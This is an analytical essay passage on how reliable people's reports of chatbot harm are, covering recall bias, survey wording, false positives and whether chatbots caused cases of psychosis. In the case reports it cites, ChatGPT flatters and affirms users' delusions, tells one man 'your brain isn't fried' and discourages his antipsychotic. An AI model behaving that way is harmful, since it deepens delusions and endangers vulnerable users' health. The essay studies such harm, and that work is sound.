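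Random mistakes alone would not produce a gap as lopsided as 49% against 19%, but some of Gemini's mistakes were lopsided too. Of 30 messages that Gemini labelled as requests to explain a person or situation, one expert agreed with the label for only nine and the other for 14. Many of the rest were requests for a verdict, which also hand over a judgement, but some were not personal questions at all. One expert found eight messages that asked for help weighing a judgement. Gemini labelled three of them correctly and another three as requests for an explanation. This mislabelling would make a participant who remembered correctly appear to have overlooked handing over a judgement. These numbers are small, however, and when the experts considered only whether a message handed over a judgement, Gemini's labels were right 78% of the time for both kinds of role.

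The survey's wording may matter more. Participants as a group ranked "Help me get more information to make a judgment" second, but it came second to last in the logs. A person who looks up facts before making up their mind could honestly choose that description, but the scheme for labelling the logs excluded factual questions. Some of the apparent memory failure is therefore probably due to different definitions.

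After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it accurately reflected their use, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Their agreement supports the labels somewhat, because the analysis included examples from their own messages. But the participants had just misjudged their own habits, so they were not well placed to check thousands of labels. Users probably do underestimate how often they ask a chatbot to decide for them, though the gap is probably smaller than in the raw figures. If so, a user who says "I only used it to think things through" may have relied on it more than they realise. None of the 52 took part because they had been harmed, so people who report harm could differ.

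Some reports and logs differ only because they measure different things. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 92.9% of the 237 who donated logs had at least one companionship-style conversation. Someone who comes mainly for entertainment and once confides in a character can still correctly give entertainment as their main reason. But the paper also reports that only 47.8% of users who gave a different main reason had such a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.9%, because both figures can be right only if most of the donors had chosen companionship.

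Broad questions about users' relationship with a chatbot seem to work better. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared survey answers from about 400 heavy users with automated labels on their conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This trend across groups can't show whether any one person's answer was right, but it does show that such answers contain information about how people behave.

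### What the chatbot said

People tend to remember the gist of a conversation long after they have forgotten the exact words. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and then showed them a sentence that either matched one they had heard or differed slightly. After about half a minute of further speech, the listeners still noticed most changes in meaning, but they were close to guessing when only the wording had changed.

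People can also misremember the gist of a conversation, particularly when they have had many similar ones. John Dean, a lawyer to President Nixon, gave the US Senate detailed accounts of their meetings about the Watergate scandal before it emerged that Nixon had taped them. In 1981, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's accounts with the tapes and found that Dean was wrong about much of what Nixon had said at one important meeting, but right about the larger fact that Nixon knew of the cover-up and supported it. By the same reasoning, a user who says "it kept telling me I was special" may deserve more confidence than one who quotes a sentence from a particular night.

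For many harm reports, gist is enough to establish the subject of the conversation but too coarse to establish fault. "It told me to stop taking my tablets" could be a fair memory of any of these replies:

- "You should stop taking them today."
- "Many people stop because of these side effects. Talk to your doctor first."
- "It's your body, and only you can decide."

A reviewer would judge these replies very differently. A frightened or hopeful reader might forget a detail like the warning in the second reply. The man with bromide poisoning may have forgotten a similar detail about what the swap was for.

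A user may also forget who raised an idea first, especially after a weeks-long delusional spiral. They can sincerely remember the chatbot proposing something they had suggested themselves, or remember the chatbot's idea as their own. This matters because introducing a delusion is a different failure from agreeing with one.

### Dates and hindsight

Users forget many exchanges before anyone asks about them. Bad advice is especially easy to forget if it didn't seem bad at the time, and users sometimes approve of harmful answers. A user who never acted on the advice has even less reason to remember it.

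People also remember events but forget when they happened, and they often place old events too close to the present. A survey about the past six months can therefore pick up a conversation from last year. A wrong date can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If a man's strange beliefs began in March and his heavy chatbot use in May, the chatbot can't have started them, though it may have made them worse. Two years later, he could easily recall the two in the opposite order. And because developers revise their rules, a user who gets the date wrong by a month could lead a reviewer to consult the wrong version of those rules. If the chat log still exists, its timestamps settle all of these questions.

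People remember events partly by rebuilding them from fragments, and knowing the outcome affects how they rebuild them. For example, a chatbot might tell two patients to "trust yourself" when they complain about their tablets. One stops taking them, relapses, and later remembers the reply as encouragement to stop. The other stays well and remembers a pleasant chat, or nothing at all. Both could be reporting their memories honestly.

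Hindsight can also make a user's account more accurate. James surely described his plan to free ChatGPT from OpenAI more accurately after he had read about another user's delusion. An interviewer should therefore ask what the user thought at the time and what changed their mind, rather than dismiss an account because it changed after the outcome.

### How memory can create a false link

Recall bias is error in memory that differs between people who were harmed and people who were not. It matters most when researchers ask both groups about their past and compare their answers. Epidemiologists worry, for example, that mothers of babies with birth defects will search their memories more thoroughly than other mothers for drugs they took in pregnancy.

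Suppose researchers interview 1,000 chatbot users who became ill and 1,000 who did not. In both groups, 20% had received bad advice, so the advice had no connection with the illness. The people who became ill have gone over their conversations many times, and 90% of those who received bad advice recall it, compared with 50% of those who received it in the other group.

| | Became ill | Stayed well |
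|---|---|---|
| Received bad advice | 200 | 200 |
| Recall bad advice | 180 | 100 |
| Do not recall any | 820 | 900 |

The reported rates are 18% and 10%. Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio, the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

odds ratio = (180 ÷ 820) / (100 ÷ 900) ≈ 2

Bad advice now appears to double the odds of illness, even though it had no effect and every report of bad advice is true. Interviewing more people would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

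Memory errors that are equally common in both groups usually have the opposite effect, making a real danger look smaller than it is, and a small study could miss it. Suppose that 40% of the ill group and 20% of the well group had received bad advice, a real odds ratio of about 2.7. If, in each group, half of those who received bad advice remember it and 10% of those who didn't wrongly think they did, 26% of the ill group and 18% of the well group will report bad advice. The odds ratio falls to 1.6.

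Recall bias can also hide harm completely. Illness may damage memory, and someone who still trusts the chatbot may not regard its advice as bad. If 36% of the ill group received bad advice but only half of them recall it, the reported rate is 18%. If 20% of the well group received bad advice and 90% of them recall it, their reported rate is also 18%, so the reports show no link between bad advice and illness.

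It's not yet clear which of these errors is more common in reports of chatbot harm. Parry and colleagues leave open whether errors in reported media use are random, but they cite several studies in which the errors varied with how much people used the media, and one in which they varied with well-being. One of the review's researchers writes on the website Flux that there is evidence that psychologically distressed people are even worse at estimating their use. This is a reason for caution, but larger errors may only obscure a real link between use and distress, unless distressed people tend to err in a particular direction, which could create a false link.

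### Recording events sooner

The simplest remedy is to shorten the time between the event and the question. A daily diary can record what a user asked, what they understood the answer to mean and what they did next, before they know how things will turn out. In a trial that Phang and colleagues ran with the MIT Media Lab, participants answered questions about their mood after each day's required ChatGPT session, and the researchers estimated their usage time from account data. *Cyberoception* (2025) shortened the gap further by asking people about their smartphone use every 30 minutes, where earlier studies had asked daily or weekly. A chatbot study could ask a question or two after each conversation.

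Such methods require a lot of effort from participants. Of the 2,539 people who joined the trial, 981 completed it, and if those who were struggling dropped out more often, the diaries would miss the people who mattered most. People may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which is one reason Karnam and colleagues preferred to collect past conversations. A diary also has to be started before the harm happens, so diaries can't help with most complaints or lawsuits.

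For those cases, the best option is an interview with the log open. The interviewer should first record what the user remembers without help, as Cheng and colleagues did with their survey, because reading the log will change the memory. They can then find the conversation together, check its date and wording, and read the surrounding messages. The user can explain what a reply meant to them and whether they acted on it. For future research, Cheng and colleagues suggest a version of this in which users label some of their own messages with what they wanted and what resulted. It would also help to learn which replies users had forgotten, because an interviewer who looks up only the remembered ones will miss them.

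All of this is possible only if the chat log still exists. If a safety plan includes deleting the chat history, as it did for the patient who called his chatbot Noah, the clinician could first ask whether the patient wants someone they trust to keep a copy.

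## How questions and expectations shape answers

Even an honest user with a perfect memory can answer differently depending on the question. She may say yes if a researcher asks whether the chatbot upset her, but if asked how the conversation went, she may call it useful and leave out the upsetting part.

### Helpful volunteers and leading questions

The psychiatrist Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that people who volunteer for a study usually want it to succeed. They look for clues to what the researcher hopes to find and tend to behave accordingly. These clues, which Orne called demand characteristics, include rumours about the study, its procedure and whatever the volunteer learned when signing up. A demand effect is the resulting change in people's answers.

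Orne's group told acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour to do five push-ups, and they typically asked, "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in a short experiment were told to do the same, and they typically asked, "Where?" In another test, volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of sums, with 224 additions on each, and one kept going until the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne describes this work as highly informal, with three or four people in each group. Doing boring sums for a researcher is also very different from telling him something untrue.

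He thought volunteers try to be good participants largely without realising it, rather than deliberately lying. He also suspected that when clues are very obvious, people who notice what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. An advertisement that mentions harm could therefore make some volunteers more cautious.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, whatever the researcher wants. Someone who fell in love with a chatbot may hide it even from a researcher who is clearly looking for such cases. Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. A leading question suggests its own answer or presupposes something the person never said. The table shows how each could affect answers to a question about chatbot harm.

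| Distortion | Wording that invites it | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | "We are studying the damage chatbots do. Have they affected your mood?" | "We are studying everyday technology. Have chatbots affected your mood, for better or worse, or not at all?" |
| Social desirability | "Are you emotionally dependent on a chatbot?" | "Some people discuss their feelings with a chatbot every day, and others never do. How often do you?" |
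| Agreement bias | "Do you agree that chatbots have made you lonelier?" | "Since you started using chatbots, have you felt more lonely, less lonely or about the same?" |
| Leading question | "How badly did the chatbot's advice affect you?" | "Did you act on the chatbot's advice? If so, what happened?" |

Social desirability will often lead users to underreport harm, while the other three wordings would probably lead them to overreport it. The better loneliness question also covers only an outcome, so users don't have to decide whether the chatbot caused it.

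### Two studies that asked about harm

For their study of 19 users' chat logs, Moore and colleagues sought volunteers for research on "whether chatbots sometimes act in ways that could unintentionally cause harm". The word "whether" leaves the question open, though volunteers could easily guess which answer would be more interesting. The recruitment page for SPIRALS, the same research group, now refers to "how chatbot conversations can sometimes cause harm", which presupposes that they can. This wording could influence the descriptions volunteers write. It matters less for the paper's main findings, which come from the logs, because a survey can't change messages people have already sent.

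Chandra and colleagues relied much more heavily on survey answers, which they collected from 283 US adults between July and September 2024. About 96% of the submissions they analysed came through UserTesting, a platform that pays people for product feedback, and those participants received about $10 each. The researchers also tried Prolific but stopped early because of quality problems. To qualify, people had to say that using a chatbot had affected them negatively, which gave anyone who wanted the money a reason to say so.

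The main section of the survey began, "Please think of the last time when you experienced negative psychological impacts", and offered an example for anyone who had trouble answering. It then asked, "What did the agent do or not do that impacted you negatively?" Like the survey's definition of harm, this question presupposes that the agent was the cause. That is understandable after the screening, but respondents who now suspect that a divorce or a lost job was the real reason have little encouragement to say so. The definition beside the next question listed stress, anxiety, depression and low self-esteem as possible harms.

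Participants also chose from lists of 15 chatbot behaviours and 12 psychological effects, or wrote in their own. Nearly all the options were negative, and some were accusations, such as "tried to lie to/deceive me". Someone who received a wrong answer could tick that box as well as the one for inaccurate responses, even if the chatbot had not tried to deceive them. The number of ticks for lying would therefore be poor evidence of misbehaviour.

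But the survey also had several safeguards. People described the episode in their own words before they saw the lists, and they could attach screenshots or a link to the conversation. When asked how badly the episode had affected their daily lives, people chose "barely noticeable" or "no noticeable impact" for 141 of the 290 episodes, or 49%. That would be surprising if the wording had pushed them hard to exaggerate.

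The study's design may even have led participants to leave out some harm. They could describe up to three episodes, but each extra one meant answering about 35 more questions, and the 283 participants described only 297 episodes in total. Still, the study aimed to catalogue kinds of harm rather than count cases, and its questions suit that purpose.

### Opinions about other people

Most people in a general survey have no chatbot harm of their own to report, but many have heard about someone else's. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report the results:

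| Effect on people who use chatbots for support | With loneliness | With depression | With stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots mostly hurt them | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| Chatbots mostly help them | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Pew Research Center (2026) worded its questionnaire carefully. It varied the order of "help" and "hurt" from person to person and let people answer "neither" or "not sure", as 41% to 49% did. By contrast, an Elon University poll described in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) presented two opposing statements: 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36% that it will help them find more. Offering both sides guards against agreement bias, but the two figures add up to 100%, so nobody is counted as undecided. If Pew's loneliness results left out everyone who answered "neither" or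 "not sure", the share answering "hurt" would rise from 39% to 67%.

Uncertainty also affects comparisons between age groups. In a Pew survey, about 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, but 40% of the older group were unsure. Among people who took a side, 68% of the younger group and 74% of the older group chose "hurt". Younger adults were therefore more likely to take a side, but those who did were no more pessimistic than their older counterparts.

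None of these answers is a harm report, because none says that a chatbot harmed a particular person. Someone who has never used a chatbot can answer based on news coverage, and there is no log or medical record to check the answer against. A single well-publicised suicide could persuade a million people that chatbots are dangerous, so the number of people who believe this doesn't show how many have been harmed.

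People are much less negative about their own experience. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a survey of 496 Americans, and Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports a separate poll from February.

| Question | Source | Worse or hurt | Better or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's loneliness | Kikuchi and colleagues | 39% | 19% |
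| One's own loneliness | Verasight | 5% | 10% |
| One's own happiness | Pew Research Center | 5% | 8% |
| One's own relationships | Pew Research Center | 7% | 6% |

These percentages include people who don't use chatbots. In the Verasight survey, 40% had never talked to one. Among the rest, about 8% said talking to chatbots made them feel lonelier, and 17% said it made them feel less lonely.

People often believe that the media influence others more than themselves, a tendency the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. That may explain part of the gap, but the questions were also about different people. Pew asked about people who seek support for loneliness, while Verasight's figures include people who may have used a chatbot only for recipes or spreadsheets. Chatbots could harm most of the lonely people who depend on them and still make only 5% of the public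 lonelier. Some users may also be unaware of harm or unwilling to admit it.

How reliable a report is also depends on the kind of harm. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These are first-hand answers, but "manipulated" could describe anything from an annoying sales pitch to weeks of encouragement to leave a spouse, so the 22% can't be read as a rate of misbehaviour.

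### When true cases are rare

The 5% in Verasight's survey amounts to about 25 people. Serious harm is presumably much rarer, so a few false reports can outnumber the true ones. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether a chatbot's advice has ever put them in hospital. It has happened to 20 of them, and all 20 say yes. If 1% of the other 9,980 also say yes, there are about 100 false reports. Only about 17% of the 120 reports are then true, and the measured rate is 1.2%, six times the true rate of 0.2%.

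The general formula is:

reported rate = true rate × share of true cases reported + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Underreporting changes the total much less. If only 10 of the 20 harmed people reported harm, the count would fall from 120 to 110. The survey would still overestimate the rate more than fivefold, despite missing half of the people who were harmed.

Researchers could correct for false positives only if they knew the false-positive rate very precisely. If the rate was 1% but they assumed it was 0.8%, they would estimate 40 true cases, twice the real number. If they assumed it was 1.2%, they would estimate none.

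Common problems are easier to measure. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people had become too reliant on a chatbot and all of them said so, the same 1% error rate would add only 80 false reports, and 96% of the reports would be true.

### Careless, joking and AI-written answers

False positives can occur even without a leading question. Some people click at random to finish quickly, and others give absurd answers because they find them funny. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked members of an online panel open to anyone whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those under 30, 12% said yes.

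Panels that recruit people at random can do better. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), the fuller report on the June 2026 survey, reports that quality checks led the researchers to remove only two people. The checks looked for respondents who left a great many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer. But someone who answered most questions sensibly and invented one dramatic event would have passed.

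Chatbots can now supply the answers. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in only 1% of the 712,930 Prolific submissions they checked, but in 55% of those cases ChatGPT had supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference. That is about 0.55% of all submissions, nearly three times the true rate of harm in the hospital example. But a chatbot wouldn't always answer yes to a question about harm, and some workers may have used it only to polish a true account.

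Workers used AI more often in studies that took longer or paid more, so a well-paid survey asking for a detailed story of harm could attract AI-assisted answers. Those who used AI ran little risk of losing their pay, since researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions involving it, including all 60 in which the study had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was available. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers, but 53% of the affected submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed answers. Because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, identifying a few repeat users would remove most of the problem.

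### Interviews

An interviewer can ask what "manipulated" means and may notice when a story doesn't make sense, but the conversation can also shape the story. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral, a term the paper takes from recent media reports. So all nine had applied the label to themselves before the interviews.

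Over an hour, even a careful interviewer will show more interest in some details than in others, and people who want to help will say more about those. But rapport can bring out things people would never put on a form. The young man who called his chatbot Noah told a peer-support worker about it only after the worker had gained his trust. Interviewers should therefore be warm but ask open questions.

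Orne warned about questions at the end of an experiment that invite participants to deny having noticed a deception. An experimenter who has used actors asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and neither of them pursues it, because a yes could spoil the data. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". An interviewer who asks a chatbot user, "And you'd never had any problems like this before?" may get a similar result, since a story without earlier problems suits them both.

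Many people have also told their story several times before they meet a researcher, perhaps to relatives, a support group, a journalist or a lawyer. They may keep the parts that listeners responded to and drop the rest. The account becomes more fluent and consistent, which can make it sound more trustworthy than it is. Retelling doesn't make the account false, though. Comparing it with an early message to a friend can help show what has changed.

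Support groups also give their members a shared vocabulary. Some people Yang and colleagues interviewed had come to believe that their chatbot was "sentient" or an "emergent consciousness". If several members of one group use the same phrase, they may have learned it from each other, or they may be remembering what a chatbot wrote. In one log that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot told the user that a message had caused "emergent behavior".

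The press also uses the term "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. In psychosis, delusions occur alongside problems such as hallucinations, disorganised thinking and difficulty functioning. But someone who has read the headlines may say "I had AI psychosis" after believing something strange for a week, while someone with a serious illness may answer no to a question about psychosis because they don't accept the word. It is better to ask what the person believed, how sure they were and what they did about it.

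### How large demand effects are

Experiments suggest that demand effects are often small. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers hoped to find made no detectable difference to the results on average. Even paying people to give the expected response had no consistent effect.

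*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested how far participants' behaviour could shift when the researchers changed what participants thought they wanted. Across 11 classic tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely responses vary), and the paper concludes that typical demand effects, the shifts caused by participants' beliefs about what researchers want, are probably modest. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, finds that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

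The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) passes on a less reassuring explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result. Participants may not have been paying attention, and a hint can't influence someone who doesn't read it. People who volunteer to discuss a very painful time in their lives are likely to read much more closely.

The result also may not carry over to surveys of chatbot harm. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether hints changed the difference between two groups in an experiment. If a hint made everyone's answers more negative by the same amount, that difference would stay the same. A survey of chatbot harm usually has no second group, so its estimate would include the whole shift.

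Even a small effect can matter when harm is rare. For a question that half of people answer yes to, 0.13 standard deviations is 6.5 percentage points. For the hospital question, with a true rate of 0.2%, the same effect is about 0.6 points, which would almost quadruple the reported rate. This is only an illustration, because the 11 tasks did not measure reports of harm.

Most people know whether they have been in hospital, so wording is unlikely to make many of them invent a stay. Whether a chatbot left them feeling "worse" is much more open to interpretation. Expecting harm can even produce real distress, a nocebo effect, so an honest report may still be wrong about the cause. Interviews differ further from the experiments because, as Mummolo and Peterson point out, automated online surveys lack the personal contact through which researchers most easily reveal their expectations. The evidence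 is therefore fairly reassuring about online questions on concrete events, but much less so about interviews on emotional harm.

### Asking better questions

An invitation to discuss "your experiences with chatbots, good or bad" would give fewer clues about the expected answers than one about harm, but it would also attract fewer people who had been harmed. If there are 20 cases per 10,000 people, researchers would have to survey 100,000 people to find 200. Researchers who need detailed cases will probably have to keep advertising for them, but they can still begin with a neutral request, such as "Tell me about the conversation."

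Questions should offer harm, benefit, no effect and "not sure" as answers, as Pew's did, and vary the order of the first two. Researchers could also measure the demand effect by adapting de Quidt and colleagues' method. They could tell a random half of the sample that they expect to find harm and the other half that they expect to find benefits. If the two halves gave very different answers, the results would depend too much on expectations to be taken at face value.

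Researchers can also ask the same questions about other technologies. If people blame search engines or social media for their sleeplessness as often as they blame chatbots, the answers may reflect a general unease about technology. Researchers can also ask about an invented chatbot. Every report of harm from it must be false, so the share of people who report harm would give a rough false-positive rate, though probably not one precise enough to correct an estimate of very rare harm.

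The most valuable step is to follow up with the people who say yes. In the hospital example, that means asking 120 people, rather than 10,000, what happened, when, and whether they still have the chat log. If this ruled out 90 of the 100 false reports and two of the 20 true ones, the share of reports that were true would rise from 17% to 64% (18 of 28).

Following up only the people who answered yes would miss everyone who wrongly answered no. Calling a random sample of those who answered no would be very inefficient, because even if ten of them had been harmed, 500 calls would reach an average of only 0.5 of those ten. It would be better to first ask everyone about hospital stays, without mentioning chatbots, and then interview everyone who reports one.

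## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A user may be wrong to blame the chatbot even if a follow-up interview confirms a hospital stay, weeks of heavy chatbot use beforehand and a log full of bad advice. "The chatbot harmed me" implies that without the chatbot, the user would have stayed well, or at least been less ill. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the user has to infer it, just as a doctor or a judge would.

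Whether the chatbot caused the harm depends on whether the alternative is no chatbot or a well-behaved one. A man who falls ill after chatting through the night for a week might have fallen ill even if every reply had been sensible, because he would have lost just as much sleep. In that case, he would be right that using the chatbot harmed him, but its bad replies would not be the reason. To blame the replies, he has to compare what happened with a week of talking to a well-behaved chatbot, rather than a week without one.

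### Rival explanations

An illness can begin before heavy chatbot use and lead to it. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available all night. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises the possibility that people's existing vulnerabilities lead them to seek out more intense conversations. Early signs of psychosis can also appear long before anyone calls a doctor, so heavy use that started before a hospital admission may still have started after the illness.

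The use and the illness can also share a cause. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists publicly reported cases, including a 41-year-old man who developed delusions about AI after using it at work for long periods. He had a history of drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormone supplements and was hardly sleeping. Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret. If the sleep loss came first, it may explain both the chatting and the delusions. But if the chatting kept him awake, the chatbot harmed him through sleep loss, and a researcher who treated sleep loss as a rival explanation would wrongly conclude that the chatbot didn't cause the harm.

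Coincidence probably explains some cases. Suppose 10 million people start using a chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. About 500 of the new users would have one within three months even if the chatbot were harmless, and all of them could truthfully say that they started using the chatbot before they fell ill.

Expecting harm can produce symptoms. A user who has read that chatbots damage people's minds may become anxious after a long conversation and notice odd thoughts they would usually ignore.

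Several of these explanations can be true at once. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that even post-traumatic stress disorder and drug-induced psychosis, which are named for a cause, seem to require some predisposition as well. If removing either the sleepless nights or the chatbot alone would have kept a woman well, then both caused her illness.

### Starting, worsening and colouring an illness

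In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous describes four roles a chatbot can play in psychosis. Three of them correspond to different claims about what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Role | What the chatbot did | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Started the illness | The person would have stayed well |
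| Amplifier | Worsened an existing illness | The person would have been less ill |
| Object | Gave the delusion its subject | The person would have been about as ill, with different beliefs |

Torous imagines somebody who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia, so the chatbot is only the object. In another of his examples, the chatbot is an amplifier because a patient is managing an illness well until a fake romance with it keeps them up all night. In the fourth role, co-author, the chatbot and the user develop a story together that encourages risky acts. His example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot supported his plan.

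A chatbot can do harm by changing the content of a delusion it didn't cause. A man who would have been deluded anyway may be much safer believing that the radio is talking about him than believing that his tablets are poison.

Torous thinks chatbots very rarely act as catalysts and that such cases are very hard to prove. He says psychiatrists are not seeing people arrive at hospital saying "AI caused this". But patients often don't volunteer how they use chatbots, and someone who still trusts a chatbot wouldn't blame it, so the lack of such statements is fairly weak evidence that these cases are rare.

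Medical records give some support to his view. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, identified 28 patients at a Tennessee medical centre whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Raters classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three, with one case fitting no role. The raters had clinicians' notes but no chat logs, so they often had little evidence to judge from.

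Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but the raters chose "catalyst" for only three. That category requires a previously healthy person, and 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication. The same caution applies to the Human Line Project's accounts, where Morrin and colleagues suspected a first mental illness in 44.9% and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%. These figures don't show that chatbots mostly start illnesses, because a first illness during chatbot use can have other causes. The raters of these accounts also found it hard to recognise a first illness, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35.

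### Reasons to blame the chatbot or oneself

People may prefer to blame a chatbot because it is easier than accepting an illness that could return or admitting to drug use. Parents may find it easier than wondering whether their child inherited the illness from them. Blaming a chatbot also offers more hope than blaming family history, because a person can delete the app.

Users have equally strong reasons to blame themselves. They typed the messages, often ignored friends' warnings, and may feel foolish for believing a machine. Someone with a psychiatric diagnosis may blame the illness for anything that goes wrong, and so may their doctors. Advice aimed at users can reinforce self-blame. When a group of psychiatrists recommended better "AI literacy" as one way to prevent chatbot-related psychosis, Jutla objected in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* that this shifts attention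 away from the technology.

It's unclear which tendency is stronger among people who report harm. Either way, a report is more believable when the person making it also names causes that embarrass them. One patient called his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", listing drugs first and AI as one of several causes.

### Three patients

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes that patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, a liquid preparation of the same drug, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he talked at length with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o.

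He later gave his doctors the transcript. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it mostly encouraged him. It wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked about mania, it suggested that his wish for care was a sign of strength. The conversation began after he had taken the drugs, so it can't have led him to take them. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

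In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. This narrower claim is easier to support. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the drug, and he agreed to take it after doctors had detained him and his family had restricted his access to a laptop. That sequence fits his explanation, but he refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, when restricting chatbots was still part of his care plan. He evidently had other reasons for refusing, so he might have refused the first time even without ChatGPT's advice.

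He also tried the same prompt in a different language model, which suggested he see a doctor. That gives some idea of what a better chatbot might have written. But the test left out the long conversation that came before the prompt, and he might not have followed the advice.

The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's report had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia when she reached hospital. Doctors looked for a physical illness and found none. The mania cleared up over three weeks of treatment at home, but she became depressed about two months after her first visit. This pattern is typical of bipolar disorder, which was her final diagnosis. Bipolar disorder often runs in families, and hers had a history of mood disorders. She had also been anxious and depressed before, with suicidal thoughts. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could have brought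 on the first episode earlier or made it worse. Her five-hour conversations with it at night fit either possibility, but they could also have happened because the mania was already keeping her awake.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case of the three. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had a history of depression and anxiety but not of psychosis, and was taking methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it couldn't replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it reassured her that she wasn't crazy, and a few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

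She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. The delusions returned three months later, after she lost sleep because of a flight.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT clearly helped her first delusions form. But they note that the second episode developed largely without its encouragement, which suggests that its role may have been coincidental. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Jutla told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of her psychosis. This is compatible with his objection to blaming users, since a product can be at fault without being the only cause.

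### Scoring a case with a drug-safety checklist

Drug-safety specialists often have to judge whether a medicine caused one patient's illness. A common tool is the ten-question Naranjo scale, published in 1981. A total of 9 or more means the drug's role is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table applies the scale to Ms A's first episode, following the scoring instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs.

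| Question | Ms A and ChatGPT | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | No | 0 |
| Did the illness begin after the exposure? | Apparently, soon after her first conversations | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes, but she also received antipsychotics | 0 |
| Did it return with renewed exposure? | Yes, but other things had changed too | 0 or +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | Yes, the stimulant and sleep loss | −1 |
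| Did it return with a placebo? | No equivalent | 0 |
| Did blood tests find a toxic level? | No equivalent | 0 |
| Did a higher dose make it worse? | Unclear | 0 |
| Had she reacted this way before? | She had never used a chatbot | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | Yes, doctors observed it | +1 |
| **Total** | | **2 or 4** |

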